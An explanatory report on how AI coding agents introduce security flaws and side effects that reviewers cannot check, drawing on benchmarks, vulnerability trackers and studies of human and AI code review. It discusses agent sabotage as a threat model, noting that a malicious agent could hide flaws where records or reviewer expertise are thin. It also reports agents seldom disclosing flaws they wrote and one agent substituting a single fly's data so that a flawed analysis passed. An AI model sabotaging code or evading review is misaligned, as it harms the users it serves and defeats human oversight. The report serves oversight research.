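# Side effects and subtle sabotage by AI agents that overseers cannot check

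## What makes a harm uncheckable for an overseer?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code repository. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent issues a command, reads the output and picks the next command, sometimes for hundreds of rounds before it hands over a result. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the parties who shape what an agent does: a developer trains the model, a deployer builds a product around it and connects the tools, and a user sets the goal. Any of them can be the overseer, the person or model that judges the agent's work, whether to approve it or to produce a training signal.

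For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, occasionally watched it run, and inspected the result afterwards. They talked mostly about inspecting the result. At that stage, a reviewer may have a diff (a listing of the lines the agent added and removed), some test results, and the agent's own summary of its changes.

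A side effect is a change an agent causes that was not part of the task, whether or not anyone intended it. In a standard example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water in its path, because nothing in its objective concerns the vase. Side effects can occur even when the goal is not a bad one. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) describes a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules but drives through a puddle and drenches people on the pavement, because its model leaves out the fact that people dislike being soaked.

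Sabotage is knowingly undermining the work or interests of the people an agent works for. In its 2026 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the term to a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses that access, on its own initiative, to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises risk. A hidden vulnerability is a security flaw in code that passes all its functional tests. Functional tests check that software does what the user requested, whereas security tests check that known kinds of attack fail.

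*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions a small example of such a flaw. A user asks an agent for a document importer that accepts archives. An archive is a single file, such as a .zip or a .tar, that packs many others together, each under its own name. The importer appends each name to the path of its own folder and writes the file there. This works for ordinary archives, where a file named `report.txt` is saved in the import folder. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so a file named `../../evil.sh` is saved somewhere else on the machine. The security company Snyk disclosed this flaw in thousands of projects in 2018. According to its *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, an attacker can use the flaw to overwrite a program, then run it remotely or wait for somebody to start it.

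People may not be able to judge reliably whether a piece of work is harmless when the harm lies in its consequences and not in the text before them. With the importer, a reviewer can miss a harmful consequence for four reasons: it is missing from the record, it is in the record but the reviewer doesn't understand it, it hasn't happened yet, or nobody looked for it.

### Four ways a consequence escapes review

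Suppose the agent writes the importer in Python and unpacks archives with the standard library's `extractall`. Whether that line is dangerous depends on the Python installation that runs it. By default, the call writes files under whatever names the archive contains in versions up to 3.13, and blocks writes outside the destination folder from 3.14. According to *PEP 706* (Viktorin, 2023), the proposal behind the change, companies that repackage Python may want to switch the default early, so even the version number may not show which default applies. The diff is identical in every case, so a reviewer who knows the library thoroughly still cannot tell from it what will happen on the server.

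This condition is called partial observation because the overseer sees only part of what the agent did or caused. More information solves it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan proposes activity logs that keep some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later analysis, and Shavit and colleagues suggest giving users a ledger of the agent's actions. The importer's reviewer needs only a note of which Python the server runs and with which settings.

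Even with all of that and the full source, a reviewer may lack the skill to see the harm. In Snyk's Java version of the flaw, the problem is in one line out of seven, where the program joins the destination folder to a name from the archive without checking the name. Spotting it requires knowing that names in archives can contain those double dots. Many people never learn this, because ordinary archiving tools don't usually let anyone create such a file. Viktorin remarks that the Python call "looks benign in a code review". One developer in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said of the agent's code: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The code may have been fine, but the developer was in no position to know. A longer log would not have changed that, though more skill, or help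 from someone who had it, could have.

Saisubramanian and colleagues draw the same distinction for an agent's own perception. A robot can detect that it has scratched a wall without recognising that the scratch is undesirable.

The gap in skill can also be between the overseer and the agent. Weak supervision means training or judging a model with labels from an overseer less capable than the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and argues that humans could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. The paper is concerned with future models, and studies the problem by using small models to supervise large ones. But the agent that writes the importer doesn't have to be superhuman for this problem to arise. A reviewer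 who has never heard of path traversal (the technical name for the double-dot trick) is, on this one point, a weak supervisor of any agent that knows about it.

Even an expert with the complete record cannot observe the harm on the day of review, because it has not happened yet. No crafted archive has arrived, no file is in the wrong place, and a perfect log of the agent's session would contain only successful imports. The damage depends on what an attacker later chooses to do, and expert forecasts of such choices can be badly wrong, as happened with the flaw in Python's library. The advisory for that flaw, OSV's *PSF-2007-2* (2007), dates from August 2007. That year a maintainer ended the discussion by asserting that the module "does nothing wrong" and that no practical exploit was known or even possible, and added a warning to the documentation. According to PortSwigger's *Python path traversal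 bug from 2007 still present*, researchers at the security company Trellix found the flaw again fifteen years later, used it to run their own code through several real programs, and estimated that about 350,000 open-source repositories were affected.

The repair also turned out to have a flaw. A reviewer who insisted on Python's new extraction filter in 2024 was following sensible advice. Then GCVE's *CVE-2025-4330* (2025), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, disclosed a way around the filter using links that point outside the destination folder.

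Checking for harms of this sort takes calendar time, and somebody has to keep the records, go on watching, and still be able to undo the damage when it shows. Skill can shorten the wait, so the line between harms that need time and harms that need skill is not sharp. For example, someone who knows the attack can build a crafted archive and feed it to the importer the same day, as a security test does. But a test reveals early only those harms that someone has already thought of. Chan notes that people may recognise some harmful behaviour as harmful only long after it occurs, and offers the diffuse effects of social media as a possible parallel. It is hard to see what test could find such harms on release day.

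Review can also come too late to undo a harm. In a hypothetical from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices when it is too late for a refund. They advise that actions that can be reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first.

A harm can also go unnoticed because nobody reads the dangerous line, even when it is on the screen, the reviewer would understand it, and the attack is well known. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to the requests. Wu and colleagues observe that people who build software this way check whether it works and rarely inspect the code. For the importer, they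 would check by importing an ordinary archive, which works correctly and so doesn't reveal the danger.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. At least one did read and approve every line, but that will take longer as agents work unattended for longer. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common each habit is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and warns that it can begin unnoticed, long before any particular failure.

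Overseers' limited time was a problem before coding agents existed. Amodei and colleagues wanted a cleaning robot to maximise how happy a user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Side effects that the long inspection would have penalised then don't affect the score. The remedy is to spend more working hours on each decision or to have fewer decisions to review. Waiting longer doesn't help if nobody examines the work in the meantime.

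### Why one cure does not serve for another

Information is the easiest remedy for organisations to supply, since software can generate it without limit, but it is also where the remedies most obviously conflict. Mitchell and colleagues say an overseer would have to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices, tool arguments and exchanges with other components during a run. This material is long and dense, and it arrives faster than people can read it. Adding it all to the importer's record would fill the gap about the Python version but quite possibly make the answer hard to find. Chan concedes that information reduces no risk until someone has a process for acting on it.

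Expertise is also not enough by itself. A security specialist who receives only the summary "archive import added, all tests pass" cannot use that expertise to judge whether the change is harmful.

Supervising an agent may even erode the skill needed to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that months of approving an agent's code have this effect. They draw on Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets and the less ready the operator is when something goes wrong. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents remains uncertain. Some loss of skill seems plausible, though. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood code they had not written only superficially,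 and that even small changes to it took them a long time.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control but lose the substance. It proposes asking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgement. Authority and protection don't determine whether a harm can be checked, because a reviewer who has found and understood the flaw in the importer has checked it, even if they can't stop the release. The other three are useful for diagnosing a failed review. After a crafted archive has done its damage, investigators can learn almost nothing about what to repair from the fact that a human signed off, because the reviewer could have lacked the version number, the training, the time or knowledge that only became available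 later.

### One line of code, several possible causes

None of this depends on why the agent wrote the flaw, and error, recklessness and sabotage can all produce exactly the same line of code. A model that learned to program from public code and tutorials could repeat the flaw without intending harm. Snyk traces its spread in Java to handwritten snippets that developers shared on sites such as StackOverflow, and PortSwigger reports a Trellix researcher's complaint that most third-party tutorials seemed to teach the unsafe use of Python's module. A reckless agent might have seen the documentation's warning about untrusted archives but skipped the check because the task didn't mention attackers. A malicious agent might have written the flaw to get into the server later.

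Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation performed by a model". A code reviewer cannot see this property, because the diff contains only the computation's output. The report's test for misalignment is whether a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object, and it allows that such understanding might require interpretability tools (instruments for reading a model's internal workings) that may not exist yet. Evidence about how visible a harm is therefore does not settle what caused it, or vice versa.

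Whether a flaw is deliberate can still be correlated with how hard it is to check. Honest mistakes occur both on lines that reviewers study and on lines they skip, but an agent that wants its flaw to survive has a reason to put it where the record is thin or the reviewer lacks the expertise to judge it. Success at catching mistakes may therefore be weak evidence that reviewers would catch sabotage, even in the same kind of code. Sabotage also requires a different response. If the importer's flaw was a mistake, its owner patches the line and searches for the same mistake elsewhere, but if the agent put it there on purpose, the owner has to doubt everything else that agent wrote.

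## How often is working AI-written code insecure?

When researchers choose programming tasks where a security mistake is easy to make, most of the working code that leading agents write contains the mistake. Scans of ordinary AI-written code find flaws in a much smaller share of it, but those scans are also less thorough.

The most demanding test is the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where the archive importer came from. Wu and colleagues took 115 vulnerabilities from the public CVE register, and security experts rebuilt another 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each of the 150, the researchers cut the code around the flaw out of the project and asked an agent to write it again. They did this at three sizes (a function, a whole file, and a source tree with a median of about 2,500 lines), which gave 450 tasks.

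The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. One agent drafted them without seeing the fix, then a second agent and five human experts rewrote any clause that revealed the fix or required the vulnerable design. Hidden tests grade the resulting code, with about eleven functional tests per scenario and about seven security tests that carry out a real attack on the running program. The experts rewrote many of the security tests they inherited because those tests only searched the program's text, so an agent could have passed by adding the right comment. The researchers also pasted each fix into the vulnerable code as comments and discarded any task whose security tests then passed.

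Six agents each attempted every task once, at their highest reasoning settings and without internet access. The last column shows results from rerunning four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
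| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | – |

For each of the six models, between 72% and 82% of working solutions could be attacked. Kimi-K3 had the best functional score and the worst security score, so a user who picked an agent by how often its code works could have picked the least secure one.

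These rates come from tasks chosen to be hard, so they are not rates for ordinary code. Wu and colleagues scored each candidate from the public register by how many files its fix touched, how many lines the fix changed and how large the project was, then drew the hardest ones in each language. More fundamentally, every task involves code where somebody had already made the security mistake. The original code would score zero on security by construction, so the benchmark can't show that agents do worse than human programmers. On the other hand, the security tests can make code look safer than it is, because they try only the known attack and the code may have other holes.

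A less selective test, which the security company Veracode ran on more than 100 models in 2026, found a lower rate of insecure code. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that roughly 44% of the tasks ended in a detectable vulnerability of a well-known type when the prompt gave no security guidance. The average pass rate was 56%, up from 55% the year before. These rates depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, so I'd put more weight on comparisons within one study, where the tasks stay the same.

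### Flaws that depend on an unstated rule

Agents in the benchmark did best on memory safety, where the danger is that a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. About a third of those attempts (34.3%) were both functional and secure. The agents almost never avoided two other weaknesses. They avoided information exposure, where a response reveals data the requester shouldn't see, in one of 144 attempts (0.7%). They avoided server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker couldn't reach directly, in three of 126 attempts (2.4%). These two figures come from only eight and seven scenarios, respectively, but all six models did badly on both.

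Two of the cases from Wu and colleagues help explain the difference. In one, the agent had to restore part of libheif, an image library. The missing function follows references from one image to another, and in a malformed file the list of references can be empty. Five of the six agents wrote code that handled the empty list. Qwen3.8-Max never discussed the danger during its run, but it wrote a loop that stops when the list runs out, as careful programmers routinely do.

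The other case comes from LocalAI, a program for serving AI models. The missing function fetches whatever a URL points to, and a URL beginning with `file://` points to the server's own disk. The official fix adds a single check that the file is inside the models folder. The instructions didn't include this limit, and all six agents wrote code that would read any file for anyone who asked. GPT-5.6-Sol had tested its version on files, but they were all inside the permitted folder.

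The function itself doesn't show which files a stranger is allowed to read. Agents write this kind of flaw because they lack that information, and it is hard for a human reviewer with only the diff to catch because they lack it too.

Working longer didn't make the code much more secure. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns (steps in an agent's run) and produced secure solutions for the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns. Comparing models could mislead because they differ in many other ways, but within each model, too, secure solutions mostly took about as many turns as vulnerable ones. Only Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 spent markedly more turns on their secure solutions, and they did so when they rebuilt a whole source tree.

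An AI agent can put extra effort into testing and still miss a security flaw, as Kimi-K3 did on a settings importer. The importer reads files in YAML, a text format for settings. Kimi-K3 used the Java library's standard loading command, which creates any object that the file names, so an attacker can make the server write files or contact an outside machine. Kimi-K3 then wrote its own test program, found that a corrupt archive would count as a success, fixed this, and went from 27 checks to 33. None of the 33 checks tried a hostile file, so they did not expose the flaw. The importer passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

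The reminder to write secure code helped much more than extra turns for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues reran. It raised their scores by 16 to 22 percentage points and barely changed how often their code worked, so these agents evidently had some security knowledge that they weren't using. But even GPT-5.6-Sol still failed more than half the tasks, and scores for information exposure and request forgery remained among the lowest. A general request for security doesn't tell an agent who is allowed to see what.

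*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures into three types. In an omission, the agent leaves out a defence that the task needed, for example by renaming the variables around a dangerous command but leaving the command in place. An inadequacy is a defence that an attacker can get around. One agent tried to keep file paths inside a folder by comparing them as plain text, which ignores how a computer interprets a path. An introduction is a new flaw that the agent adds while doing the job, such as a password written into the code. Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 of these failures in 1,030 runs, but all the runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old small model, so the types are more useful today than the count. Inadequacies may mislead reviewers most, because reviewers see a defence and may not ask whether it works.

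### How one flaw becomes a template

The security experts working with Wu and colleagues also examined 120 failed runs and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap may also lead an agent to restore the original design, but their benchmark wasn't built to test this. Of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions, 21% were secure when it filled a gap in an existing file, compared with 36% when it rebuilt a source tree. For the other models, the share rose less or stayed about the same.

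In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of other code in the same project.

In their more controlled experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications from scratch. In some runs the project was otherwise empty. In others it contained vulnerable or repaired versions of up to five finished applications that the new one didn't depend on. Compared with the empty project, the vulnerable versions lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three models, while the repaired versions raised it by 4.4 points.

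The other experiment used real open-source projects in C and C++, languages in which memory mistakes are common. Agents filled in missing code at the site of a known vulnerability. Similar code elsewhere in the project either had the necessary safety check or lacked it. Across five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

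The difference between bad examples and good ones is 35.4 points in C and C++ and 7.8 points in the web applications. The 3.4-point figure for the web applications isn't comparable with the 35.4 points because it compares bad examples with no examples. The effect is probably much larger in C and C++ because an agent can't complete a function in the middle of a real project without reading the code around it.

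The large figure also applies only where the project contains closely similar code elsewhere. Sun and colleagues started from 804 vulnerabilities with a fix confined to one function. An automatic search found sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of them. The researchers reviewed about 50 of those by hand and kept 20. Twenty task pairs from five projects is a small sample, although the results for all five models changed in the same direction.

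Agents look for code that does something similar to what they are writing and follow it. A sloppy project doesn't seem to make them careless in general, since the results barely changed when the neighbouring applications had only types of flaw that couldn't occur in the new one. In one pair of tasks, a nearby file contained almost the same logic as the missing piece, and GPT-5.6 Sol read that file both times. Its code checked that the data would fit in memory when the file did, and left the check out when the researchers had removed it from the file.

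Once somebody accepts the agent's version, the project has two examples of the unsafe pattern for the next agent to find. Sun and colleagues saw signs that five vulnerable examples nearby do more harm than one when agents are told to follow the existing style. They studied only a single step, so the longer cycle, in which a project gets steadily worse with each contribution, is their extrapolation. A repaired flaw can help in the same way, by becoming a good example, which is a reason to fix known flaws before handing a project to agents, as they recommend.

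Prompts changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between working in good and bad surrounding code was 25 to 49 points when the prompt gave no guidance. Developers have good reasons to want consistent code, but an instruction to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general request for secure code, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of good surrounding code, which suggests that agents relied less on existing code of both kinds rather than becoming better at telling safe patterns from unsafe ones.

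Sun and colleagues asked agents running on three models to review vulnerable solutions they had just written for bugs. On average, the agents named the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain the code, they cited another place in the project with a similar flaw 76.5% of the time. Such explanations are weak evidence on their own, since an agent may construct them after the fact, but here they agree with the experiment's results. The agents rarely warned of the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the possibility in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

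The researchers put the question only to agents whose code had the flaw, so the 69.9% figure doesn't measure how often the same agents would report bugs in sound code. That rate matters a good deal for anyone who wants to use them as reviewers. The figure also doesn't show that an agent knew about the flaw while writing the code, which sabotage would require.

AI models may also put the same flaw into unrelated projects. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a classifier to identify AI-written code in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. It found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects and suggests that the models are the shared source. If so, an attacker who works out one such flaw can search for it everywhere. Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech also points out this danger in the university's *Bad Vibes*.

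### What public records can and cannot show

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2026) reports a scan of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. That is far below the benchmark's figures, but most files in a project offer little opportunity for a security mistake, and an automatic scan is unlikely to detect a missing rule like the one in LocalAI.

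In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 pull requests that concerned security from 33,596 that AI agents had submitted by August 2025. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. They scanned each project before and after the change, and in 104 cases (15.4%) the scanner flagged at least one new problem. These warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and more than a third of them were about inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker might use to slow a program down but not to take it over.

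Confirmed cases come from *Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker run by Zhao's group at Georgia Tech SSLab. For each public security advisory, it finds the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the flaw, then traces the project's history back to the commit that introduced the faulty lines. It checks that earlier commit for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, and a language model then assesses whether the commit caused the flaw. By 24 March 2026, the tracker listed 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity, from 46,831 advisories.

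Agent-written flaws do get into released software, and some are serious. But dividing 78 by 46,831 doesn't give a useful estimate, because only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace, and a commit without a signature may still contain AI-written code. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao said that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound and that the remaining cases weren't necessarily human-written. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project that has more than 300 advisories and appears to rely heavily on AI-written code. Its developers had removed most of the signatures, so his group could confirm only about 20 cases. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, he makes an informed guess, based on projects like OpenClaw, that the true total is five to ten times the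 detected one, or roughly 400 to 700.

Signatures can't be used to rank the tools either. Claude Code appears most often in the tracker, but it always signs its commits, while the suggestions that GitHub Copilot makes as a programmer types leave no trace.

The tracker's monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Some of this rise could reflect more AI-written code. Zhao said that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in a recent month. People are also disclosing far more vulnerabilities of every kind. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub from January to late September 2026, against about 3,500 in each of the three previous years. The count of AI-linked flaws could therefore rise even if agents write safer code than they used to.

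An AI signature in a vulnerability's history doesn't mean that AI caused the vulnerability. Segal and colleagues looked for signs of agents in the commits that advisories cite, which are typically the fixes. They found them for 469 advisories, after discarding 29 in which a person's name matched a tool's. Sometimes a tool contributes to both the flaw and the fix. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes how GitHub Copilot introduced a flaw in the hysteria2 project that risked letting outsiders run commands, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed it. Human and AI-written lines also mix within a single change, so a signature shows that a tool took part but not who wrote the faulty line.

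Even perfect attribution of flaws to agents or people wouldn't show whether a person would have avoided an agent's mistake. *AI Code in the Wild* finds AI use concentrated in tests, documentation and the code that connects components, while people still write most of the core logic and security-critical settings. A raw comparison of flaw rates would therefore partly measure the difference in tasks. A fair comparison would need people and agents to do the same tasks, and someone to search both sets of code equally hard for flaws. Public vulnerability records can't provide that.

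## How much do human and AI reviewers catch?

Review catches a flaw only if someone reads the change and notices the flaw. Most AI-written changes to public projects show no sign that a person read them. Developers who do read code often miss well-known security flaws unless someone tells them to look. The best AI reviewers find most of the known bugs in tests on public projects, but a much smaller share in tests on private ones.

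### Who reads the changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the same 33,596 AI-written pull requests from which Rabbi and colleagues drew their security sample. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human participation. Because the figures are based on recorded activity, they count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer studied it closely and approved it without a comment. They also count a maintainer who typed "lgtm" (looks good to me) without reading anything as a human reviewer.

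People don't seem to neglect code because an AI wrote it. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of AI-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones. Both totals include changes that received no review. The 16% figure therefore probably has more to do with which projects receive AI-written changes than with how people treat them. However, about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were orders to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

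Reviewers may take more care with security-related changes. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 such changes in the same collection. Maintainers merged these less often than other AI-written changes and took longer over them, although a long wait can also mean that nobody had looked at the change yet. Rejection was more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with security topics.

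Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026 in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, regardless of how many changes they submitted. It therefore seems to come from prolific contributors whose changes get less review, rather than from a general habit of accepting AI code without review.

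Bodkin and colleagues kept a separate count for 42 accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a single quarter, mostly with automation. The review rate for these accounts fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

Attention per line has dropped for everyone else too. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output grew to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments across that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%, so the decline is roughly what unchanged effort would produce.

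He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, documented the same pressure on reviewers at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Among the 802 developers studied, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

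The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Here too, human review fell because there were too many changes to read, not because AI had written them. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those that the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review.

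### What human readers notice

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) used an online experiment to test whether developers miss a security flaw because they lack skill or because they aren't looking for it. Developers reviewed a change in which the program failed to check what users typed, a mistake that can let an attacker slip commands into a database. Everything they needed to spot the flaw was on the screen. Those who missed it could then look again, knowing that it was there. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed this common and easily detected flaw, but a significant portion of those who missed it found it once they knew it existed.

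*Less is More* (2022) reports a similar experiment with two planted flaws. One was a password scrambled with MD5, a method security specialists have long considered broken. Of the roughly 33 developers who got ordinary review instructions, 21% noticed the MD5 flaw and 3% (one person) noticed the other. Among the 117 developers who were also told to focus on security, about 62% noticed the MD5 flaw and about 46% noticed the other.

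The instruction helped a lot, much as the one-sentence reminder did for the agents that Wu and colleagues tested, but many developers still missed a flaw they were looking for. When developers in the ordinary group explained why they had overlooked the MD5 flaw, ten mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience, five had focused on something other than security, and four had made wrong assumptions about the code. Maintainers reviewing their own project might do better than volunteers in an experiment because they know the code, or worse because they have many other changes to review.

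A reviewer who checks only an agent's final answer can miss a faulty method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork for the research institute Data Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly's data to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the substitution only when they traced the agent's steps, and their lead called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

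He also described a mistake that is even harder to see. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowing what a system can and can't do, seeing its actions, controlling what it may do, and being able to step in before the damage is done. In their experience, builders tend to provide ways of stepping in, such as a pause button, but neglect to give people the knowledge they need to decide when to use them. The raw record of what agents did is a poor substitute for that knowledge because it can be very long. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of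 American presidents.

### What AI reviewers notice

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 cases built from real bugs in the histories of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people discovered the rest afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the proposed change and the project as it stood at the time, but was not told that the change contained a bug. A review counted as a success if one of its five top-ranked comments identified the bug.

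In one test, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, which is a strong reason to use an AI reviewer alongside a human one. The test did not include later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the best score today is probably higher.

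Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. People count as catching 50% only because of how the researchers chose the cases, so the combined figure shows that the two complement each other but doesn't estimate what a mixed team would catch in practice.

On two very large private codebases, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The private code was also certainly absent from the models' training data, while old open-source projects may have been included.

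The AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in about 8% of their steps. Some trusted what the author had written about the change. In a case from Selenium, a browser automation tool, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do.

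Other tests give much lower scores. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine systems detected about a third of 174 known bugs. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, is older than Opus 5. The team's own review systems worked from the text of the change, while Yang and colleagues' systems could explore the whole project. The bugs were different too, so the gap between a third and 72% doesn't measure progress alone.

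Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected only 8.1% of the known bugs in that test, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by how useful its comments were would not learn how many bugs it missed. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that AI reviewers raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, but this measures agreement with people, who also miss many issues.

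Unlike these tests, *Broken by Default* (2026) concentrates on security. The researchers took 89 pieces of code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable and asked the models that had written them for a security review. The models flagged 70 (79%) and missed 19. Sun and colleagues measured a somewhat lower detection rate, 69.9%, when agents reviewed their own vulnerable work.

A reviewer can get a high detection rate on vulnerable code by flagging everything, though. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models often find fault with correct code, and more detailed prompts can make this worse. Each false alarm takes time from people who already have too much to read. In a controlled study cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who worked with AI-generated reviews found more minor problems than those without them, but no additional serious ones, and saved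 no time.

### How many flaws get through

The share of flaws that reviewers catch is roughly the share of changes they read multiplied by the share of flaws they spot in those changes. If they read 80% of changes and spot half the flaws in them, they catch 40% of all flaws and miss the other 60%.

| Changes read | Flaws a reader spots | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|
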